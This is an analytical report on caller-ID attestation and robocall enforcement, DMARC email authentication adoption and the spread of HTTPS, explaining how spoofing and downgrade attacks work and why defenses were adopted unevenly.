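TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* confirms that the originating company had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks, and it also describes several kinds of misuse. In about 1,000 tracebacks, a company further along the route had given the call an A or a B, which only the originating provider may do. In some cases the company named in the signature had not handled the call, and a few companies kept signing with revoked certificates. About 75 tracebacks involved a false number with an A. About 45 involved false numbers with an A on calls from a hacked calling platform,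 where the signature may correctly identify a company that is itself a victim.

The apparent source of the calls also changed. About half of tracebacks ended at a foreign company in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. This drop may not mean that the rules on gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the country, have worked. The Traceback Group relies on companies' own statements about where they are based, including those in their database filings, and it has found companies that claim to be American but appear to be overseas.

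The American Bankers Association describes how callers abroad can appear domestic. They set up an American phone company, which places the call to the victim. When the victim answers, a second internet call connects them to a scammer overseas. Some of the fall in foreign origin is therefore probably due to foreign callers moving to American companies to avoid the scrutiny that foreign calls receive. Tracebacks cannot show how much of the fall this explains.

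New providers also keep appearing. Tracebacks identified an average of 30 or more each month in 2025, most with database filings that placed them in the United States. Some filings used the stolen identities of real companies. The Traceback Group has also found groups of companies that show signs of common control and seem to be alter egos of one another. When one loses access to the network, another can carry its calls.

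Traceback findings do not describe robocalls as a whole, because investigators choose which suspicious calls to trace from outside sources. If they concentrated on bank impersonation one year and health insurance sales the next, the share of traced calls that were signed could change even if the wider traffic did not. Tracebacks also leave out lawful calls, so they cannot show whether illegal calls are more or less likely than lawful ones to carry an A-level attestation.

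### How much an A changes the odds

TransNexus counts both robocalls and other calls. In August 2026, it classified 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls as robocalls. It gives an overall rate of 3.2% "among all calls", but under a heading about signed robocalls, so it is unclear whether the figure includes unsigned calls.

Weighting each rate by that level's share of all calls helps to check this. The average robocall rate for calls with a known level is:

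(33.8 × 1.6% + 5.7 × 3.8% + 8.0 × 7.8%) ÷ 47.5 = 2.9%

This figure is below 3.2% by more than rounding can explain. The overall 3.2% rate therefore probably includes unsigned calls, about 3.5% of which would have to be robocalls to raise the average that far. This is not conclusive, because TransNexus counts another 7.3% of calls as signed without giving their attestation level. If about 5% of those were robocalls, the rate for signed calls alone would also be 3.2%.

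| Calls | Robocalls per 1,000 | Odds of a robocall |
|---|---|---|
| Level A | 16 | 1 to 62 |
| Overall | 32 | 1 to 30 |
| Level C | 78 | 1 to 12 |

With no other information about a call, the odds that it is a robocall are about 1 to 30. An A multiplies those odds by 0.49, which lowers them to about 1 to 62. If the right starting point is instead the 2.9% average for calls with a known level, the multiplier is 0.54. Either way, an A only cuts the odds roughly in half. Because the call was already unlikely to be a robocall, the absolute change is small. Starting from odds of 1 to 30, there are about 16 fewer robocalls per 1,000 calls with an A than per 1,000 calls overall.

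A C-level signature raises the odds that a call is a robocall about two and a half times, but 922 of every 1,000 C-level calls are not robocalls. A phone company that blocked all C-level calls would stop about 12 other calls for each robocall. If the overall rate does cover all calls, a missing signature is an even weaker warning. Unsigned calls would be only slightly more likely than average to be robocalls, probably because so many legitimate calls lose their signatures in transit.

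These are averages for calls that reached TransNexus' customers, and they depend on how the company recognises robocalls. Some robocalls are legal, so the odds that a call is fraudulent could differ considerably from these figures.

### Finding the companies responsible

Defenders of signing say the level was never the most useful part of a signature, because a signature also identifies the company that signed the call. TransNexus ranks companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. Among the ten highest in August 2026, robocalls made up 69% of C-level calls, compared with 7.8% of C-level calls in general. By that measure, knowing that one of these ten signed a C-level call raises the odds that it is a robocall by a factor of about 26. This somewhat overstates how useful the signer's identity is, because TransNexus chose the ten for their high robocall rates. A terminating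 provider would benefit only if the same companies' rates stayed high the following month.

The attestation level means little when the signer is dishonest. The same ten companies gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed in August 2026. In September 2025, the top ten gave an A to 89.4%, according to TransNexus.

The case for pursuing companies is stronger because a small number of them seem to carry most illegal calls. ZipDX told the FCC in December 2025 that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. The Robocall Mitigation Database had nearly 11,000 filings a few months later. ZipDX's percentages come from one company's sample and may not hold for all illegal calls. New companies also appear every month, so the 25 names may be different a year later.

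Since September 2025, phone companies have had to sign calls with their own certificates, which has made signatures better at identifying them. STI-GA (2026), the Governance Authority that sets the conditions for signing credentials, reports that more than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, most of them between June and September. It says tracebacks are faster because the signature now identifies each originating provider directly.

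### What enforcement achieved

Project Point of No Entry, an FTC effort against gateway providers, is the best evidence that enforcement can stop robocalls. Prasad and colleagues took the recordings from its 31 enforcement actions, which drew on 1,353 tracebacks, and looked for matching messages in the honeypots, using software that groups near-identical recordings into campaigns. The targeted campaigns made up 5.5% of the Observatory's grouped calls, a large share for so few actions. About 99% of the targeted campaigns stopped.

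This overstates how many robocallers stopped, because the researchers defined a campaign by its audio. An operator who recorded a new message would count as ending one campaign and starting another. Many campaigns are also short-lived, with just over half of the callback numbers at the Observatory in use for less than a day. Without a comparison group of campaigns that the FTC left alone, it is hard to say how many would have ended anyway.

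Enforcement was also slow. The Observatory detected 96 campaigns before the first call listed for each in the enforcement record, by an average of 387 days. The campaigns that lasted longest spread their calls across several carriers. One, which threatened to disconnect people's electricity within 30 minutes, used ten, so an order against one carrier would have left it nine others.

Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database is a stronger penalty in principle, because it can cut a company off from the network. Bercu (2025), who heads the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that the power to remove companies or order others to block them "gives real teeth to the regime." In December 2024 the FCC issued an order covering more than 2,000 deficient filings. STI-GA found only 52 possible matches between the companies on the order's list and those registered to sign calls. By the end of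 2025, just seven faced losing their signing credentials as a result.

Some of the difference had innocent causes. Some companies had let an old filing lapse because an affiliate or owner had another, and others quickly filed again with the FCC's help. But the ability to refile also helps companies that the FCC meant to exclude. STI-GA counts companies rather than calls, so its report does not show whether the removals reduced illegal traffic. In the same year, STI-GA revoked the credentials of 99 companies for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, far more than it revoked because of the removals.

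Fines have been a weak deterrent. In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any penalties under the main robocall law. The FCC has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, and its list of referrals goes back to 2018. In May 2026 the FCC proposed base fines of $1,000 for each improperly graded call and $2,500 for each call that resulted from a company failing to vet the provider that sent it. Larger fines will have little effect if the companies that owe them disappear.

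For this reason, the FCC now wants to put more responsibility on the companies that accept the calls. These companies have money and customers to lose, but they also earn revenue from the calls. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other companies kept accepting scam calls from one provider, SK Teleco, after numerous tracebacks had identified it as the source. Under the May 2026 proposals, a phone company would have to check who owns each provider that sends it calls, speak to one of the provider's leaders, and look for links to companies that other phone companies have cut off. It would also have to monitor each provider's calls and stop serving any provider that the evidence showed was likely to send illegal ones.

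These duties would make a new corporate identity more expensive to create, and they would apply to signed and unsigned calls alike. Their effect would depend heavily on how quickly companies acted on evidence against a provider. The FCC suggested allowing up to 30 days, while ZipDX asked it to consider 72 hours. As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted either limit.

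## Email authentication: why most domains publish a policy and fewer enforce it

Unlike most phone subscribers, the owner of an email domain can publish an instruction telling receivers what to do with messages that fail authentication. By December 2025, 58% of the 100,000 most popular domains had a record for this purpose, but the owners of about half of those domains ask receivers to do nothing. Strict instructions can block legitimate mail, and many owners published a record because of rules set by the large mailbox providers, which accept the weakest instruction.

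### One forged message, from sending to checking

Suppose a fraudster wants a bank's customer to believe that a message came from the bank, which owns the domain bank.example. The fraudster owns attacker.example and runs a mail server. Every email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address to report a failed delivery, while the customer's mail program displays the From address. The protocol that carries email does not require the two to match, so the fraudster puts an attacker.example address on the envelope and a bank.example address in the From line.

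The customer's mailbox provider starts with the Sender Policy Framework (SPF). It looks up the envelope domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, where the domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail. The fraudster wrote the list for attacker.example and included the sending server, so the message passes SPF. This does not show that the bank sent the message, because SPF does not check the From address.

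The provider then checks for DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a digital signature that covers the body of the message and some of its header lines, including the From line. The signature names a domain, whose owner publishes the matching public key in the DNS. The fraudster can sign as attacker.example, and the signature will be valid. Leaving the message unsigned may work too. As Länge, Ballreich and colleagues explain in *From Matrix to Metrics*, a provider can't tell whether an unsigned message is forged or comes from a sender that doesn't use DKIM.

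Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) ties both checks to the address the customer sees. The provider takes bank.example from the From line, finds the bank's DMARC record in the DNS, and looks for an SPF or DKIM pass from a matching, or "aligned", domain. Under the default "relaxed" setting, the two domains only have to belong to the same organisation, so a valid signature from news.bank.example would count. Under the "strict" setting, they must be identical. A genuine message from the bank needs only one aligned pass. The forged message passed both checks for attacker.example, which does not align with bank.example, so it fails DMARC.

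The bank's record also contains a policy for messages that fail. With "none", the bank asks for no action. With "quarantine", it asks the provider to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder. With "reject", it asks the provider to refuse the message, so the customer never sees it. If the bank has no DMARC record, the provider does not perform the DMARC check.

These policies are only requests to the providers that receive the mail. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a provider may deliver a message that fails the DMARC check even if the domain's policy is reject, and may refuse a message that passes. People who measure DMARC use say that a domain "enforces" it when the domain's owner asks for quarantine or reject, whether or not receivers comply.

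When a domain enforces its policy, a missing signature is a stronger warning in email than on a phone call. A bank that publishes a "reject" policy tells receivers that its real mail should always pass authentication, so they can treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery.

DMARC's protection is narrow, however. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised its use, but not that the owner is honest. DMARC also does not detect lookalike domains or check the display name, which is free text, such as "Bank Support", that many mail programs show beside or instead of the address.

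### Two decades of standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published SPF in 2006 and DKIM in 2007. A group of companies that included Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo released DMARC in 2012. A description of DMARC appeared in the IETF's document series in 2015 as RFC 7489, but it was only informational and outside the formal standards process, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing your DMARC records for DMARCbis*. Adoption was slow. Länge and colleagues cite measurements from before 2019 in which fewer than 5% of domains had DMARC.

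*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) reports that DMARC joined the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, when three new documents replaced the old one. For more than two years, Google and Yahoo had already required large senders to use it. Most existing records still work, but the revision removed a setting that let domain owners apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. It also added a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, which forgers can invent.

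### Why honest mail fails the checks

Email authentication can also fail in transit. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who uses an alumni address, which a university forwards to the customer's real mailbox. SPF will most likely fail because the forwarded message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list of authorized servers. The DKIM signature usually remains valid because the university has not changed the message. The standard therefore requires domains with a reject policy to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

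Mailing lists are harder because they often break both checks. List software may add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the body, which invalidates the author's DKIM signature. It also sends the message from the list's server with the list's envelope address, so SPF passes for the list's domain and not the author's. Neither check then passes for the domain in the From address, so the message fails DMARC even though its author wrote it.

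When someone posts to a mailing list from a work address and their employer's domain has a reject policy, some subscribers' mailbox providers will refuse the message. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list, even though the addresses still work.

This became a widespread problem in April 2014, when Yahoo and AOL adopted reject policies for their consumer domains. Mailing list developers responded by changing the From line to either the list's address or a modified version of the author's. The messages then pass, but readers no longer see the author's real address in its usual place. The IETF also developed ARC, a protocol finalised in 2019 that lets a forwarder record and sign the authentication results it saw. The receiver still has to decide which forwarders to trust, much as a phone company has to trust an intermediate provider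 that signs a call.

Experts disagree about which domains should use reject. Länge and colleagues recommend it as the final setting for every domain owner, after a trial period. Herr and Levine say that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish it. Owners of such domains who still want to use reject should first set the policy to none for at least a month, then to quarantine for an equally long period, and compare the results. The standard also forbids receivers to reject a message solely because of the sender's policy, so without other evidence they must treat a reject policy as quarantine.

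Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides assessed different things. Länge and colleagues ranked policies by how well they stop forgeries, and assumed that receivers follow them. Herr and Levine also considered what happens to genuine messages. A bank can send its automated notices from a separate domain and use a reject policy there with little risk, but a university whose staff belong to hundreds of mailing lists runs a greater risk of having genuine mail rejected. Herr and Levine doubt that their advice will have much influence, because few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider the effect on their users.

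Even an organisation without mailing lists may not know everyone who sends mail in its name. A payroll service, a newsletter company and a customer support system may all use its domain, and each must authenticate correctly before the owner can safely choose a reject policy. DMARC helps owners find these services through aggregate reports, in which mailbox providers list the servers that sent mail under the domain and whether the messages passed. Providers usually send these reports daily, in a format meant for software. Herr and Levine warn that an owner may need many months of reports to be sure that all its mail passes.

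Small operators may never start this work. Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for his family, wrote in a comment on Berezin's article *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that he already struggled to get mail delivered, feared a quarantine policy would make things worse, and had no time to process the reports. The incentives favour his choice, because an owner who moves to a reject policy too early loses invoices and password resets, while many of the losses from forged mail fall on the people who receive it.

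### What the US government and the mailbox providers required

CISA's *BOD 18-01*, issued by the US Department of Homeland Security in October 2017, required federal agencies to adopt a "reject" policy within a year. Agencies had 90 days to publish at least a "none" policy with a reporting address. The directive explicitly described "none" as a temporary step, useful only together with reports.

The directive had an early effect: the email security company Agari found DMARC at 34% of federal agencies in November 2017 and 47% in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. Agari later reported 81%, but that figure may count every agency with a DMARC record, not just those with a policy of reject. The government could order its own agencies to enforce DMARC, but it had no such authority over most other domains.

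Google and Yahoo reached many more domains because senders need access to their users. In October 2023 they announced requirements for bulk senders, which took effect in February 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

| Rule | Who must comply | Weakest policy accepted | Penalty for failing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, October 2017 | Federal agencies, with some defence and intelligence exceptions | None at first, reject after one year | Receivers decide |
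| Google, February 2024 | Senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | None | Spam folder, delay or rejection |
| Yahoo, February 2024 | Senders of a "significant volume", with no stated threshold | None | Spam folder or rejection |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | Senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Outlook.com and its other consumer services | None | Junk folder or rejection |

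Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must use both, align at least one of them with the From address, and publish a DMARC record, whose policy "can be set to none". According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the bulk sender threshold once is permanently treated as a bulk sender. Google exempts forwarded and mailing list messages from the alignment requirement, which avoids the problem that Yahoo and AOL caused in 2014.

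Google also penalizes failed authentication more heavily than a missing DMARC record. It may reject mail that fails the SPF, DKIM or alignment requirements, or send it to spam. According to the FAQ's table of penalties, a sender without a DMARC record loses only access to help with delivery problems, although the same page lists an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a record.

Yahoo urges senders in its *FAQs* to publish a DMARC policy, and tells those with a forgery problem to choose "quarantine" or "reject". Länge and colleagues report that Yahoo and Google both consider a policy of "none" sufficient to begin with. Microsoft recommends "reject" in its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* but also accepts "none".

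Microsoft's pages differ on the penalty. The guidelines say that failing mail will go to the junk folder and that Microsoft may later reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes messages that Microsoft has already refused for this reason. Microsoft announced the requirements on 2 April 2025 in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) and revised the penalty in an update on 29 April, shortly before the rule took effect.

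Gmail became stricter about enforcing its sender requirements in November 2025, though the requirements stayed the same. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that by 3 November Google had added a warning of temporary and permanent rejections for mail that broke the rules. Senders now had a stronger reason to authenticate their own mail, but still no reason to ask receivers to block forgeries.

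This explains why the requirement produced so many records set to none. An owner can create one with a single line of text, without any risk to its own mail, and it satisfies all three companies. To reach reject, the owner would have to find every service that sends mail in its name, and would gain nothing more under the rules. If the rules had required reject in February 2024, senders would have had about four months from the announcement to do what federal agencies had a year to do, and many would probably have blocked their own mail.

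The rules still achieved more than the records suggest. Bulk senders had to authenticate their mail and align it with the From address, which helps mailbox providers' filters recognise it and judge each sender on its own conduct. A provider can also treat a failed check as one sign of spam even if the domain owner's policy is "none". But the owner has not asked providers to block the message, and a smaller provider with weaker filters may deliver it.

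### How many domains enforce their policy

The number of domains with DMARC records rose sharply after February 2024. Red Sift's *2.3 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* counted 2.32 million more on 18 December 2024 than on 1 February, among the 72.85 million domains it tracked. That is about 3% of the total, but Red Sift says adoption was more than twice as fast as in the same period of 2023. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* reports that the "vast majority" of domains that arrived in the surge kept their policy at "none", and predicts that they will stay there until Google or Yahoo asks for more. Both companies sell DMARC services and would gain from stricter rules.

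Two measurements that don't cover that surge give a similar overall picture. Both sample domains from Tranco, a popularity ranking that researchers often use for this purpose.

| Sample | Date | Domains with a DMARC record | Share of those records that ask for quarantine or reject on all failing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100,000 domains (Länge and colleagues) | 1 April 2025 | 55.6% | 47.0% |
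| Top million domains (Berezin) | 18 July 2026 | 45.8% | 46.9% |

Popular domains are more likely to have a record, but the share of records that enforce is almost identical. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two counts use different definitions. Länge and colleagues also look at the policy for subdomains. If a bank publishes "reject" for bank.example but "none" for its subdomains, a forger can send email from an invented address such as help@support.bank.example, so they count the record as giving no protection. Berezin counts only the main policy, and by his definition the share for the top 100,000 would be somewhat higher than 47%.

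In Berezin's larger sample, 458,467 domains had a record and about 215,000 enforced it, so roughly one in five of the top million domains enforced a policy. The share of records that enforce had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days, but one month is too short to establish a trend. The share can also fall without any owner weakening a policy, because each new record set to "none" lowers it.

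The most common record, on 58,064 domains, contains only the version number and the policy "none". Another 32,682 domains have the same record without its final semicolon, and together the two versions make up a fifth of the records in the sample. Neither gives an address for reports, so the domain owners can't learn from DMARC who is sending mail in their name. Berezin describes these records as starter policies that owners copied to satisfy a checklist and then forgot.

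Länge and colleagues scanned their 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025, which let them see how individual owners behaved. The share with a record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%, and the share with the strictest configuration (reject for the domain and its subdomains, with reports switched on) rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. Progress among these popular domains was slow, and 89% of them did not change their configuration.

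The daily scans also show whether owners treat none as a temporary step. At the start, 19,625 domains had a policy that gave recipients no protection but collected reports, which is the recommended way to begin. Eight months later, 2,225 of them, or 11%, had moved to the strictest configuration or to one that collected reports and at least quarantined all failing mail. Of the 4,069 domains that first adopted a valid record during the study, 63% began with no protection, and half of those did not collect reports either. Eighty domains went from none to quarantine and back to none. Their owners may have found real mail in spam folders, but DNS records do not show the reason.

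Large companies are more likely to enforce a policy than domain owners in general. In Red Sift's small samples of big publicly traded companies (53 German and 92 American domains), the share with a policy strict enough for mailbox providers to display the company's logo rose during 2024 from 36% to 51% in Germany and from 75% to 79% in the United States. These companies are attractive to impersonate and can pay for the work of enforcement.

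These figures count domains, not messages. A hobby site and an airline each count once, although the airline may send millions of emails a day, so the share of mail protected by an enforced policy could be much higher or lower than the share of domains that have one. Google and Microsoft handle incoming business mail for 38.6% of the domains in Berezin's sample that receive email, so their decisions about messages that fail authentication matter more than those of thousands of small providers.

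### Where attackers went

Some attackers look for domains that don't enforce DMARC. In May 2024 the FBI, the State Department and the National Security Agency warned that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, was exploiting domains with a missing DMARC record or a policy of "none". To gather intelligence, its members posed as journalists, academics and other experts on East Asia, and sent emails that appeared to come from those people's real organisations. The agencies advised domain owners to change their policy to "quarantine" or "reject". Each organisation that does so protects its own domain, but the group can still impersonate experts at organisations that haven't.

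The security company Proofpoint reported in April 2024 that the same group also used misspelled domains and personal email accounts in experts' names. DMARC does not cover either, so a group that can no longer use one domain name can turn to methods it already knows.

A thief can steal a large sum using lookalike domains alone. In 2019 the security company Check Point described how a thief took $1 million that a Chinese venture capital firm had meant to invest in an Israeli start-up. The thief registered two domains, each with an "s" added to one party's name, and used them to impersonate each party to the other. An enforced policy on the real domains would have made no difference, because none of the thief's messages used them.

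An attacker who owns a domain can also authenticate its mail, just as a phishing website can have a valid certificate. Attackers can sometimes authenticate mail from a brand's domain too. In February 2024 researchers at Guardio, a security company, described a spam operation that bought expired domains to which well-known organisations' DNS records still pointed. One was left over from an old MSN promotion, and its new owners could send authenticated mail from an MSN subdomain. Guardio found more than 8,000 affected domains and estimated that the operation sent five million messages a day. A strict DMARC policy does not correct the outdated DNS records that made this possible.

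Attackers can bypass authentication more simply by hijacking an account, because the mail then comes from the right domain. In June 2023, Microsoft described an attack on banks and other financial companies that began at a trusted supplier. The attackers took over one employee's mailbox and used it to send more than 16,000 phishing messages to the employee's contacts. Such mail passes every authentication check because it leaves through the employer's own servers, and its recipients may already know the sender.

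Relays, the servers that pass mail on for other organisations, can make forged mail pass authentication. In July 2024 Guardio reported that spammers had been sending an average of three million messages a day in the names of companies such as Disney, IBM and Nike. The messages went through Proofpoint, which handled mail for these companies. Its customers' settings accepted mail from any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, not just their own accounts. Proofpoint's servers then sent the spam on with valid signatures, so even a reject policy did not stop it. Proofpoint has since helped customers restrict which accounts they accept. This closely resembles the case of the calls from a hacked phone platform that carried an A-level attestation. In both cases, a trusted company signed messages for people it had not checked.

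These cases show that attackers can succeed by each route, but they are weaker evidence that email authentication pushed attackers toward them. The investment theft happened years before the bulk-sender rules, and Guardio dated the start of the relay abuse to January 2024, a month before the rules took effect. Attackers were using lookalike domains and stolen passwords long before most domain owners had DMARC.

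Cloudflare, which sells email filtering, reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed at least one of SPF, DKIM and DMARC. That share is similar to the 80% of robocalls that carried a signature in 2024, but it doesn't show that 89% of the messages had genuine From addresses, because a message can pass SPF for the attacker's own domain and still display a forged one.

### What fraud losses can show

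Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted contact to get an organisation to send money. Victims reported losses to the FBI of $2.74 billion in 2022, $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024, the first year of the Google and Yahoo rules. Complaints fell only slightly, from 21,489 in 2023 to 21,442 in 2024.

The 6% fall in losses is not good evidence that the rules worked, because a few very large thefts can change the annual total by more than that, and many victims never report. The rules also suit this crime poorly because they apply to bulk senders, while a criminal may need only a handful of messages to redirect a payment. Google's requirements cover mail to personal Gmail accounts but not to Google Workspace business accounts, and Microsoft's cover its consumer services, so the rules did not directly cover mail to most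 of the targets.

The losses also don't show that DMARC failed. They rose from $1.78 billion in 2019 to $2.95 billion in 2023 while many more domains adopted it, but they might have risen faster without it. The FBI's total also combines losses from forged domains, lookalike domains and hijacked accounts, and DMARC can stop only the first. If criminals had switched entirely from forging domains to hijacking accounts and stolen the same amount, the total would not have changed.

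Mailbox providers could run a better test with data they already hold. They could count how many forged messages reached an inbox for domains that recently moved to a "reject" policy, and compare that with the count for similar domains still at "none". By also tracking attacks on the same recipients from lookalike domains and hijacked accounts, they could estimate how much of the benefit was lost because attackers switched methods.

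## HTTPS: how browsers made encryption the default

Browser makers pushed harder than the large mailbox providers did. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that delivers web pages, protected 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and at least 95% on most platforms by about 2020. Chrome first labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure". Since October 2026, it has asked users for permission by default before opening one. Web traffic is now much harder to read or alter on its way to the user. Phishing continues, because phishing sites can use HTTPS too.

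### What HTTPS guarantees

Suppose a customer logs in to bank.example on a café's Wi-Fi. Over plain HTTP, the page and the customer's password travel as readable text through the café's router, its internet provider and other networks. Anyone who controls one of these can copy the password or change the page.

With HTTPS, the browser and the bank's server agree on a temporary secret key. The server sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks that the certificate names bank.example, has not expired and comes from an authority the browser trusts. If a check fails, the browser shows a full-page warning. Otherwise the two computers use the secret key to encrypt everything they exchange.

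*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes HTTPS as protection against attackers on the network. These attackers cannot read the traffic or change it undetected, and the browser can verify that it has reached the domain it requested. They can still estimate how much data passes and often see the domain's name. HTTPS does not help if someone plants malicious code in a bank's own pages. It also does not show that a domain's owner is honest, since a thief who registers bank-login.example can get a valid certificate for it.

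### How an attacker removes the encryption

The web's legacy path is plain HTTP, and an attacker may be able to force a visitor onto it. For many years, when someone typed "bank.example", the browser tried HTTP first. The bank's server then redirected it to the HTTPS address, so the visit began with one unprotected request.

An attacker on the café's network can intercept that request and open their own HTTPS connection to the bank. The attacker receives the login page, changes its HTTPS links to HTTP and sends it to the customer over HTTP. The customer sees the bank's real page, but everything they type passes through the attacker. The browser shows no certificate error because it never received a certificate. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released a tool that automated the attack.

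HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2012, removes the unprotected request. During a visit over HTTPS, the bank's server sends the browser an instruction to use only HTTPS for a set period, such as a year. The next time the customer types bank.example, the browser switches to HTTPS before it sends anything. It also won't let the customer click past a certificate error. HSTS resembles a DMARC "reject" policy, except that browsers treat it as mandatory.

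HSTS cannot protect the first visit, because the browser has not yet received the instruction and an attacker can keep it from arriving. Browsers therefore come with a preload list of domains they must always contact over HTTPS. If the bank is on the list, even a new customer's browser sends no unprotected request for the attacker to intercept. Google has also put whole domain endings, such as .app and .dev, on the list.

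Few sites used HSTS or the preload list in the years when HTTPS was spreading fastest. Felt and colleagues found in February 2017 that 3% of nearly a million popular sites sent an HSTS instruction lasting at least six months, and 0.3% were on the preload list. Site owners had some reason to hesitate, because HSTS can lock visitors out of a subdomain that still needs HTTP, and removal from the preload list can take months to reach users.

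Since 2021 Chrome has tried HTTPS first when someone types an address. But if the attempt failed, Chrome normally fell back to HTTP, so an attacker could still force a downgrade by blocking the HTTPS connection. To prevent this on sites without HSTS, the browser also had to ask the user before falling back.

### How fast HTTPS spread

Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web*, part of its Transparency Report, tracks the percentage of page loads that use HTTPS among Chrome users who share usage data. Google (2016) reported that this figure had passed 50% on desktop computers. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes the trend since 2015.

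Other researchers scan lists of websites, so a small club's site counts as much as Facebook. Felt and colleagues scanned the Alexa list of about a million popular sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) used the same list but separated the 10,000 most popular sites from the rest.

| Date | Measure | Share with HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome page loads | About 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
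| November 2016 | Desktop Chrome page loads | More than 50% | Google |
| February 2017 | Chrome page loads on Windows, United States | 63% | Felt and colleagues |
| February 2017 | Sites in the Alexa million | 40% supported it; 10% used it by default | Felt and colleagues |
| August 2017 | Sites below the top 10,000 in the Alexa million | 45% supported it | Mirian and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Chrome page loads | About 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
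| October 2025 | Chrome page loads, public sites only | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac | Thompson and colleagues |

In early 2017, most American page loads on Windows used HTTPS, but only a tenth of sites sent every visitor to it. The figures differ because people spend much of their time on a few large sites, which adopted HTTPS early. In the scans by Felt and colleagues, 87% of the top 100 sites supported HTTPS, compared with 51% of the top 100,000.

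Page-load figures also depend on how people browse. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people each run one search over HTTPS and read the same nine results over HTTP. The first opens every result in a new tab, so 10% of that person's page loads use HTTPS. The second presses the back button after each result, which reloads the search page and raises the share to about 50%.

Adoption also varied by country. In February 2017, HTTPS accounted for 36% of page loads on Windows in Japan and 29% in South Korea, compared with 63% in the United States. Felt and colleagues could not explain the difference.

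Global estimates of HTTPS use still differ. In *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, Josh Aas, who runs the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, says the worldwide share rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and then stayed there, well below Google's figures. Part of the gap may be because Let's Encrypt has long relied on data from Firefox, whose users and counting rules differ from Chrome's. Both series level off after about 2020.

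The latest evidence for sites is indirect. In April 2026, W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority* reported that Let's Encrypt was used by 60.5% of all websites and 63.9% of those with a known certificate authority. This implies that about 95% of websites (60.5 ÷ 63.9) had a certificate from an authority W3Techs could identify. The share that uses HTTPS by default is probably lower, because a site can have a certificate and still accept visitors over HTTP.

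### What caused the rise

The best evidence concerns the cost and difficulty of getting a certificate. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year to cover a single domain. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work when it expired.

Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and made getting a certificate free and automatic. When a server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt typically gives it a random value to publish at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it concludes that the applicant controls the domain and issues the certificate. The certificate lasts only 90 days, which encourages site owners to let software renew it. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates,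 and about 200 hosting companies had built the service into their products.

Mirian and colleagues found that HTTPS support varied widely by hosting company but hardly at all with a site's age or server software. Among sites outside the top 10,000, 80.6% of those hosted at Cloudflare supported HTTPS, which the company switched on automatically at no charge. The figure was 23.8% at GoDaddy, where customers generally had to pay extra or buy a better plan. Small sites also seemed more sensitive to price. Among sites that changed certificate authority, 29% of small sites moved to Let's Encrypt, which is free, compared with 7.7% of top sites.

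These are correlations, and owners who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare. OVH also provided free, automatic HTTPS, but only 49.2% of the smaller sites it hosted supported it, barely above the 45% average, possibly because OVH switched it on only for new sites. Even so, the evidence for price and automation is stronger than for any other explanation of HTTPS adoption among small sites.

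They explain much less of the growth in page loads. In early 2019, about 35% of the sites in the Alexa million that had HTTPS used Let's Encrypt, but its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new secure connections made by Firefox beta users. The busiest sites mostly bought certificates from other authorities. Many established sites also had HTTPS before they used Let's Encrypt. Of the sites that stayed in the Alexa million from 2015 to 2019 and had a Let's Encrypt certificate, 75% had previously used another authority. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, says that Let's Encrypt played a leading role but "can't claim all the credit".

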